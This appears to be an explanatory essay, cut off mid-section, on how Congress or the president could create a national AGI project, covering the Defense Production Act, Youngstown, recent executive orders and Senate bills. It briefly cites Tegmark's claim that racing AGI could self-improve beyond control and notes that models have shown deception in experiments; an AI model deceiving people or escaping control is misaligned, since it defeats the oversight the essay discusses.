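# How Congress Could Authorize a National AGI Project, and Whether It Could Act in Time

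## What a national AGI project authorized by Congress would be

A national AGI project is a proposed program in which the United States government would take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Today the most capable American models come from a few private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier labs. In some takeoff scenarios (dated forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise steeply), Washington merges the leading labs' work into one federal effort within a year or two. The president could attempt parts of that under existing law, but a lasting program with its own budget would need Congress. As of early December 2026, no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create one.

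These scenarios describe a consolidated project, meaning one program under federal direction that combines the staff, models and computing power of several frontier labs. The definition excludes a new federal laboratory that competed with OpenAI and Google, because it would not combine existing labs' resources. It also excludes a merger of two labs under private management, because the government would not direct it.

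A national project could be owned in different ways. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that the government could nationalize the developers, build its own project from scratch, or form a partnership with the companies, which might later turn into full nationalization. Whatever the legal form, they expect a successful project to need some way to prevent unauthorized AI development, such as absorbing friendly projects and blocking hostile ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that if federal orders took up enough of the country's chips, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, and the government would have something close to nationalization without buying any shares. Whether it could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed.

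### How it differs from other federal measures

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At a glance, almost any of them could look like a step toward a national project.

Regulation, even at its most severe, is the easiest alternative to distinguish from a national AGI project. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and win approval before public release, according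 to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The department could only veto what companies build, while the companies would still own the models and employ the researchers.

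With a research grant, the government pays for a line of work and mostly leaves the recipient alone. The HEALTH AI Act, a typical case listed in the law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI bills, would have the health department fund research on uses of generative AI. A contract gives the government more say, because the agency specifies what it wants and pays on delivery, but the contractor normally keeps its own management and its other customers. The Pentagon could sign very large contracts with four frontier labs that remain separate and compete with each other.

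Sanders also introduced a bill that comes closer, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, which would make certain AI companies hand over half their equity to a government-managed fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a seven-member commission would run the fund, and its shares would carry voting rights and board seats. A government with half the votes in every leading lab could presumably press them to merge, but the bill does not require that, and its main purpose is to pay the public a share of the profits. The Congressional Research Service also warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional. Some people advocate outright nationalization, such as Ackerman in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, but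 that is an opinion column from October 2026 rather than proposed legislation.

### The commission's 2024 recommendation

The closest thing to an official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study the national security implications of trade with China. It advises Congress but cannot make law. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, contains 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to ..." AGI. The Manhattan Project was the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they were voting on the whole document, so the vote is weaker evidence of how strongly each of them felt about this recommendation.

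Congress should give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. An agency could then commit to several years of purchases at once, which matters to a company deciding whether to build a data center that will take years to finish and pay off.

The commission also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the top rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government give its orders priority with suppliers. A supplier must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial ones. The commission did not list the items it had in mind. If they included advanced chips, the rating could do more to concentrate AI development than the contracts would, because other customers would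 have to wait for chips that went to the project first.

The commission's definition of AGI would make its recommendation hard to turn into a statute, because the definition contains two different standards. It begins with systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could match a competent professional in every field, and so meet the first standard, while falling well short of the best mathematician or surgeon alive. Anyone running a program to acquire AGI would need to know which standard marks its completion. The commission had not changed its wording by March 2026, when USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper on China's open AI models, cited the 2024 definition again.

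The recommendation also leaves much larger questions unsettled, including who would own the resulting models, whether the labs would merge, what the program would cost and who would oversee it. Axios (2025) asked two commissioners that February what the project would entail. Michael Kuiken, who had brought the idea to his colleagues, answered that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was hardly more specific, suggesting in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint that faster permits for data centers might be an example of how a public-private partnership could help.

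On Kuiken's account, the commission was asking for a very large procurement program, which is not necessarily a consolidated project. Kuiken correctly pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program also ran on contracts with industry, but the Manhattan Project's contractors worked under a single Army command and ran government-owned plants. A project run through contracts can be consolidated if the law or the executive branch puts the contractors under a single command, but the commission did not ask Congress to do that.

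The Manhattan Project label spread more widely than any plan did. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president, called for "moonshot" programs on the same model. A month later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2," a phrase that *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites as a sign of how far nuclear analogies have shaped AI policy. By its next annual report, the commission was promoting a different initiative, for quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

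### Objections to a race, and the case for Apollo

*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024), a reply published within a day, called an AGI race "a suicide race". Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. He argued that a system better than people at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. In his view, nobody knows how to predict or control such a system, or how to give it reliable goals, and a race leaves no time to find out and rewards whoever hands the most decisions to the machine. He concluded that the winner would lose control of the system and any infrastructure it had connected to it. His alternative is "Tool AI", systems built to strengthen particular fields such as science, health care and defense.

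The argument depends on the control problem still being unsolved when AGI systems arrive. Tegmark overstates the case by presenting this as settled science, since Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus on how hard the problem is. But that uncertainty doesn't help the commission's position much either, because if control could be anywhere from easy to impossible, a program to build AGI needs a way to find out how hard it is and a way to stop, and the recommendation provides for neither.

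Axios asked the commissioners about this worry. Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability" than the Chinese government, and acknowledged "risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. Asked whether a race called for more regulation, vice chair Randall Schriver was not concerned for the moment and worried more about complacency while China surged ahead. Both commissioners addressed which government should have AGI, but not Tegmark's claim that no government would have it in any useful sense.

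Their answer also assumes a close race with China. Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". But Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, reported that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He thought the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI.

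A national project might also provoke the rivalry it was meant to win. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argued in a paper covered by Fortune (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI rests on the assumption that rivals will accept permanent inferiority, when they are more likely to take hostile countermeasures. Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of war under a US national project as high, along with the risks of losing control of the AI and of locking in a bad political order. They want an international halt instead, but they think centralization would limit the spread of dangerous capabilities and leave a government fewer developers to coordinate if it later wanted to slow down.

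Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agree that a national effort is warranted but object to modeling it on the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They note that the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single product, whereas AGI would be useful across the economy. They argue that secrecy would concentrate power and feed public suspicion. As a warning they cite nuclear power, which lost the public's trust through its association with weapons even though, by their count, it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also doubt that America would win a race with China decided purely by construction, since China was adding power generation five times as fast.

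They prefer the Apollo program as a model, which was public and civilian. Their version would pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt the technology, and fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also expand the energy supply and build a national data infrastructure. They estimate that both historical programs cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, which would be roughly $100 billion today.

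The Apollo version is probably harder to legislate. It avoids the most contentious provision, a merger of the labs, but it covers schools, the power grid, health care and diplomacy, each of which brings in more congressional committees. A narrow bill to combine a few labs' computing power could be shorter but far more bitterly opposed.

### From a bill to a working project

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber's leaders send it to one or more committees, which can hold hearings, rewrite it or, most often, let it die. A bill that survives needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

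To start a new program, Congress may need to pass both an authorization and an appropriation. An authorization is a law that creates a program or power. It may cap spending, but it usually provides no money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend federal funds. The Constitution forbids taking money from the Treasury without an appropriation, and Congress's own rules assign the two tasks to different committees. The armed services or science committees, for example, decide what a program is for, and the appropriations committees decide, normally every year, how much it gets. This division lets Congress control spending each year without reopening every program's purpose, and it is supposed to keep policy fights out of the bills that fund the government.

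A program can therefore exist in law and have no money to spend. If Congress authorized $100 billion for an AGI project, its director could not spend any of it until Congress also appropriated the money. A single law can both authorize and appropriate if Congress writes it that way. The commission asked for both with the phrase "establish and fund."

Five milestones make it possible to compare the speed of different laws:

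- **Trigger:** the event or proposal that sets Congress moving.
- **Introduction:** the day a member files the bill.
- **Enactment:** the day it becomes law.
- **Funding:** the day an agency can first commit money to the program.
- **Operation:** the day the program starts doing what Congress created it to do.

S. 4825 was introduced on June 18, 2026. A consolidated project would count as operating only when researchers from several labs were working under federal direction, with their models and computing power in one program. Appointing a director or signing a first contract would not be enough.

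Of the five dates, the trigger is the most open to interpretation, and the choice of trigger can make Congress look quick or slow. No bill has been introduced in the more than two years since the commission's report. But an advisory report is a weak trigger, and the takeoff scenarios involve something much more alarming, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a foreign government stealing a leading model. Could Congress pass a law, and could the project start work, within one to two years of such a shock?

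## What the president could do without a new law

How fast Congress can act matters much less if the president can build the project alone. The obvious tool is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War and presidents have since used for purposes ranging from missiles to baby formula. The law professor Dan Farber sees room in it for quite heavy-handed control of the economy and suggests, in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), that a truly socialist president should study it. The act would let a president command a great deal of computing power, but it no longer contains a general power to take over a company.

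### What the Defense Production Act reaches

The act once contained such a power in Title II, which let the government requisition property. Congress let Title II and three other titles expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain. A consolidated project would need computing power, staff, some control over the companies, and their model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

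| DPA power | Computing power | Model weights | Staff | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title I: priority orders | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Title III: loans and purchases | Yes, if there is money | From a willing seller | No | Shares from a willing seller |
| Title VII: voluntary agreements | By consent | By consent | By consent | No |

Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other work. It is the legal basis for the DX rating that the US-China commission wanted for AI. To divert a material from civilian customers, the president has to find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips would probably qualify while they are in short supply. The title also covers services, which should include cloud computing.

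Model weights would be harder for the government to obtain. Labs sell access to their models, and the government could presumably place a priority order for that access. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell the weights of their best models. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years. The department could rewrite the regulation, but a court might then have to decide whether Congress meant "materials" and "services" to include secrets as valuable as these weights.

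The statute exempts employment contracts, so an order can oblige a lab to do a job but can't oblige any particular researcher to stay and do it.

Title III works by spending money, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortfall need an act of Congress, although the president can waive that rule in a national emergency. The amount of money is the bigger constraint. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion from a single pandemic law. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion, most of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. That request is less than 5 percent of what four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, by Chan's figures.

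A president could easily call AI a matter of national defense. In October 2026, Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). By then, Defense Production Act money was going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute objects to such broad use of the act, calling it "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties have used to subsidize favored industries.

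Title VII comes closest to a consolidated project. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do to carry out those agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up in August 2020, about five months into the pandemic, so that medical suppliers could coordinate production. Frontier labs could use a similar agreement to pool chips or share safety research, and perhaps to share model weights. But companies could refuse to join, or leave after joining. Title VII also provides for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service.

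### How Congress let the act lapse

The voluntary agreement power is permanent, but most of the act, including the powers in Titles I and III, expires unless Congress renews it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. It has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, for about ten months in 1990–91 and again in the fall of 2025.

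The second lapse shows how Congress handles even an easy bill. On April 10, 2025, Republican Tim Scott and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the Senate committee responsible for the act, introduced the U.S. Senate's *To extend certain authorities under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025), which would only have changed the expiry date from September 30, 2025, to September 30, 2026. Congress did not pass it, and the powers expired just before a government shutdown. On November 12, after 43 days, a funding law revived them until January 30, 2026. The annual defense policy law then extended them to September 30, 2026, the date Scott and Warren had proposed eight months earlier.

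The law firm Haynes Boone judged in its alert *Defense Production Act Lapse* that losing the authority for priority ratings was likely to have the widest effects on contractors. Agencies also could not make new DPA awards, but work they had already funded generally continued, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for the next renewal, H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to 2031. The bill would also limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, a modest restriction because the president can declare a national emergency himself. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Trump was using the act again in October, so Congress presumably extended it beyond September 30, possibly in that month's stopgap funding bill, which extended a cybersecurity law until December 11 (DiMolfetta,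 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

A project that got its chips through priority orders would therefore depend on a law that Congress has lately renewed for only months at a time. The project could lose its claim on new chips because of a budget dispute unrelated to AI.

### Seizing companies

Without a requisition power in the DPA, a president who wanted to take over a lab against its will would have to claim the power under the Constitution. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to cut off steel and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The DPA's requisition title was still in force, but the government had passed it over as too cumbersome and slow. The companies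 sued, and on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which ranks presidential acts by their relation to Congress. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is uncertain and may depend on events. When the president goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set procedures for seizing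 property and Truman had not followed them.

A priority order for chips would fall under Jackson's heading of authorized acts. Lawyers could disagree about where the seizure of a frontier lab would fall. The government's lawyers would argue that Congress has never addressed the question, which puts the case in Jackson's twilight zone. The lab would answer that Congress created a requisition power, watched it operate and let it expire in 1953. The lab's argument seems stronger, though failing to renew a power is not the same as banning its use. The Selective Service Act still contains one narrow seizure power. It lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for goods, but only goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. A general-purpose AI model would be hard to fit into that description without help from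 Congress.

Under Jackson's scheme, a bill to authorize a national AGI project carries a risk, because if Congress voted it down, a president who went ahead anyway would be in a weaker legal position than one who had never asked for authorization.

### Spending money

Even if a lab is willing, the government has to pay for what it uses. Under the Antideficiency Act, which enforces the constitutional rule on appropriations, officials may not spend or commit more than Congress has provided, and knowingly doing so is a crime. The president can direct existing budgets toward AI if the spending fits the purposes Congress set, but he cannot promise a lab ten years of funding.

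The act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except where a law allows it or in emergencies involving life or property. So a lab could not lend the government 500 researchers for free unless lawyers found an exception that applied.

### What the executive branch did in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has shown that a president can use existing funds to buy part of a company without a vote in Congress. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company. The money came from grants that the government had promised Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 semiconductor law, but had not yet paid.

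The deal would be hard to repeat with a frontier lab. Intel was already owed the money, and frontier labs have no comparable unpaid grants. The same $8.9 billion would have bought less than 2 percent of OpenAI at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. The government also did not get control of Intel, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes in AI companies with the industry, but no details were public as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

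A president can also build an AI program with resources the government already owns. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to set up a computing platform for AI-assisted science that draws on its national laboratories' supercomputers. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), applies only as far as is practicable and "consistent with law". It created a federal AI program without a new statute, but it did not merge any frontier labs.

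The administration has relied on persuasion with the labs themselves. In an order of June 2, 2026, Trump encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. The National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* joked that the companies had been "voluntold". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's policy analysis *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concluded that federal leverage under the order rests on incentives and partnership. A lab that declined would face commercial and political pressure,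 but the order gives officials no way to compel it.

The executive order of September 29, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is less ambitious than it sounds. It mainly replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The existing legal definition of AI still applies, and Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The new term therefore covers ordinary AI systems as well as the far more capable ones that researchers usually mean by superintelligence.

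On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

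Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, reported that its job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies and the public, and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the force has 120 days to answer difficult policy questions, which gives it until mid-February 2027.

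Nothing in these accounts indicates that the SI Force has its own budget or any power to direct a company. A president could give it more work, but he can delegate only the powers he has, so the SI Force, like Trump himself, could not seize a lab or spend unappropriated money. Its members can still use the authority of their own offices. For example, the Federal Trade Commission has a consulting role in voluntary agreements under the DPA, so the group could help arrange one if the labs were willing.

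### Whether executive action would be enough

The president might not need a new statute if the labs consented. In a real emergency they might want to cooperate, and the president could offer them antitrust protection, first claim on chips and large defense contracts within months. The Manhattan Project had no statute of its own until after the war, although it spent money that Congress had appropriated. Courts have sometimes allowed presidents more power than the *Youngstown* majority did. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend private claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed American hostages. No statute specifically authorized this, but Congress had long tolerated similar settlements.

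The president could also pressure labs into joining. If federal orders took up most of the country's chips, as Hastings-Woodhouse envisages, a lab might have to join to stay in business. A president might also seize a lab illegally and still get what he wanted. The Supreme Court could give the steel mills back, but a court that ordered the return of model weights would have trouble undoing what the government had already learned or built from them.

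The leading company has the least to gain from voluntarily pooling its work. It would be handing its advantage to competitors, and its investors might well sue. It is also the company a consolidated project would most need. A president could pressure it with priority orders for chips, but the company would challenge any order plainly designed to force a merger, and its researchers could resign while the courts decided.

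Executive programs are also easy to reverse. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the DPA's information-gathering power to require AI developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A future president could disband the SI Force or cancel a national project's contracts just as quickly, and companies would know this when deciding whether to move their staff and models into such a project.

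A president could probably start a partial project under existing law, beginning with computing power, and do it faster than Congress could pass a bill. But he has no lawful and reliable way to make the leading lab join, or to keep its researchers and their funding in place after the next election.

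## What the authorizing law would have to say

A law to create a consolidated project would have to provide what the president lacks, above all a lawful way to bring in the leading lab and a reason for its researchers to stay. Two Senate bills contain provisions such a law could use, though neither would merge any labs. S. 4825, Sanders's sovereign wealth fund bill, would take half of every large AI company. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing and have the department consider nationalization.

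| Clause | S. 4825 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $200 million a year in AI receipts | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train |
| Host body | A commission inside the Treasury | The Energy Department |
| Main power | Half the shares, with votes and board seats | Access to weights, code and data for testing |
| Antitrust | Ban on coordinating competitors | None |
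| Limits on private training | None | None, but no release without taking part in testing |
| Secrecy | Commission must publish its votes | Classified testing |
| Compensation | None | None |
| Court review | None | None |
| End date | None | Seven years after enactment |

An operation is a single arithmetic step that a computer performs while training a model, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

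### Which companies it covers

Congress could identify the labs by revenue, computing power used, model capabilities, or name.

S. 4825 defines the companies it covers by their revenue from data centers, the chips inside them, large models and advanced robotics. That makes sense in a bill about sharing profits, but a merger law with the same definition would cover the chip designer Nvidia and miss a lab with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the outset that its first product would be superintelligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 "TRUMP AMERICA AI" draft would let the Federal Trade Commission set the test for which companies many of its provisions cover. The draft suggests a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which could miss the same kind of lab.

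S. 2938 sets its threshold by computing power, at 10²⁶ operations. To reach it, a lab would need to run roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40 percent of their top speed for a little over three months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) explains why governments settled on this kind of threshold. Regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. They can estimate the computing power beforehand, and only a few companies can afford that much. A law based on computing power can therefore apply before the model exists, and S. 2938 covers anyone who takes steps to start a large enough training run.

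The exact training-compute threshold greatly affects which models a law would cover. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its best model of 2023. That is twice the 10²⁵ threshold S. 4825 uses to define a large model, but a fifth of the threshold in S. 2938.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If a new method made training ten times as efficient, a lab could build the equivalent of a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations and fall outside S. 2938. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which needs the president's signature, like a bill. S. 4825 handles this better by having the Treasury adjust the threshold every year to keep it equivalent to the original, without going back to Congress. Even a yearly adjustment might be too slow in a takeoff scenario, where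 AI systems are themselves improving the training methods.

Belfield expects thresholds to rise over time so that they still cover only a few systems. But adjusting for efficiency would lower them, because a model of a given ability needs fewer operations each year. A falling threshold would be a nuisance in a testing requirement, but in a merger law it could nationalize dozens of companies that nobody had in mind when the law passed.

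A definition based on capabilities avoids the problem. According to Roll Call, the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. The drawback, as Belfield describes, is that someone has to test the model first. A lab could also dispute the result, and even quite ordinary models have shown deception in experiments.

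The simplest way to define which labs the law covers is to list them. Lawyers would object that this violates the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial. But Congress named TikTok and its parent ByteDance in the 2024 law that ordered TikTok's sale, and a federal appeals court rejected the companies' attainder claim. The most workable definition is probably a list of labs, plus a compute threshold above which the government could add newcomers.

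The law would also need to define which parts of a company belong to its AI lab. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, which also owns a search engine and YouTube. S. 4825 would give each covered company 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, and the AI business could share no directors with a company outside AI. That is a very optimistic deadline for splitting up a company of Alphabet's size. A project law could avoid the split by taking over only the models, the research staff's contracts and a share of the data centers. To discourage covered companies from moving their legal home abroad, S. 4825 would also have the government, in many cases, still tax those that did as American companies.

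### Who runs it

The law would need to name a host organization to sign the contracts, hold the model weights and receive the money. If Congress did not name one, the president would have to assign the work to an existing agency, whose own statutes might not allow it.

Existing bills place AI oversight in different parts of the government. S. 2938 would put its testing program in the Energy Department. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have put an AI safety office in the Commerce Department. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposes a new cabinet-level agency. All of these bodies would supervise other people's models, which is a very different job from building one.

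An existing department could start soonest because it already has budget accounts, lawyers and security officers, and the Energy Department also has classified supercomputers. But an existing department would have trouble matching AI salaries. Even S. 4825, which frees its commission from civil service hiring rules, caps staff salaries at a federal pay level below $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers earn many times that. An independent agency led by several commissioners, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would give the White House somewhat less control over the project. It would have the same trouble with salaries unless Congress exempted it from federal pay limits, and a laboratory is hard to run by committee.

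A government corporation, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, can own property and sign contracts in its own name, and Congress can let it set its own pay. Federal law allows an agency to create or acquire a corporation to do its work only where Congress has specifically authorized it, so the authorizing law would have to include this option. In a contractor-run laboratory, the government owns the site and an outside organization employs the staff. The University of California ran Los Alamos this way during the Manhattan Project, and contractors still run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Researchers could move to such a laboratory without becoming civil servants. Choosing the contractor could be hard, because Anthropic's researchers, for example, might not want to work for OpenAI.

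Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter program. Lockheed Martin leads that program, while allied governments share the costs and get access according to what they pay. Belfield acknowledges that the program is notorious for delays and overruns. He ranks a national project above private and allied ones for security, but below both for peacefulness and resistance to misuse. Allies also have bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominate steps in making advanced chips. To include allies, Congress would have to let foreign governments contribute money and see some of the project's secrets.

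A contractor-run laboratory under the Energy Department is probably the fastest choice, because the department already knows how to write such contracts.

### Control of the companies

S. 4825 shows how Congress could take a large stake in a company without buying it. The bill would impose a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would halve the existing owners' stake. It would have to issue the shares even if its charter limited their number or required a shareholder vote. Whenever it issued more stock later, including stock for employees, it would owe the government a matching amount. A company that handed over too few shares would face a penalty calculated as if the tax rate were 60 percent.

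S. 4825 would also let the government's directors put public safety and a few other listed goals ahead of the company's finances, and nobody could sue them for it. Normally, a director who gave the company's best model to a competitor would risk a shareholder lawsuit. A consolidated project would need a provision like this for every director of a participating lab, unless the government bought the labs outright.

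The government could not use the shares to merge companies, because the bill forbids it. The seven-member commission that manages the shares may not use its rights in competing companies "in any manner that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating," how they compete. If the commission voted at both OpenAI and Anthropic to merge the two, it would be coordinating how they compete, because the merger would end the competition between them.

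Abstaining would not help. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs approval from more than half of all outstanding voting shares. The government would hold exactly half, so the private shareholders could never reach a majority by themselves. The clause would therefore probably block even a merger that both companies wanted.

*An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, questions whether anyone could enforce the clause, since the government's representatives on every board would share the same goals and tend to vote alike. That may be true of pricing or hiring, but other shareholders would notice if two labs merged or trained one model on their combined chips. To turn S. 4825 into a merger law, Congress would have to replace the ban with an instruction to combine the companies.

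### Chips, weights and staff

Chips are the easiest resource to provide for in the law, because the Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. The project's law could grant the same power without the act's expiry date. It could also let the government take over data centers that are already running, which would save the years it takes to build new ones.

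S. 2938 has the strongest existing language on model weights. Developers would have to give the energy secretary, on request, the weights, the underlying code, the training data and details of how they trained the model. The minimum fine for refusing would be $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A company spending tens of billions on AI might decide to pay that, though a court could impose a larger fine.

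But the secretary could ask only for what the testing program needs. The bill doesn't let the government train a better model from the weights, or show one lab's code to another lab's engineers. A project law would have to grant the right to copy, modify and combine the models, and settle who owns the result. It should also cover models still in training, or the government might acquire a model that the lab was about to replace.

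A power to stop a model is easier to draft than a power to use one. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members unveiled a bill in July 2026 that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The government could use such a power without owning the company or understanding its code.

The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, so Congress would have to attract researchers to the project rather than assign them to it. Much of their pay comes in company stock, so a law that took over the labs without replacing that stock would give them a good reason to leave. The law would also have to override the confidentiality agreements researchers have signed. Otherwise a researcher from one lab could be sued for explaining its training methods to a new colleague from another, and the merged labs would share little of what they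 know.

### Why S. 2938 authorizes no takeover

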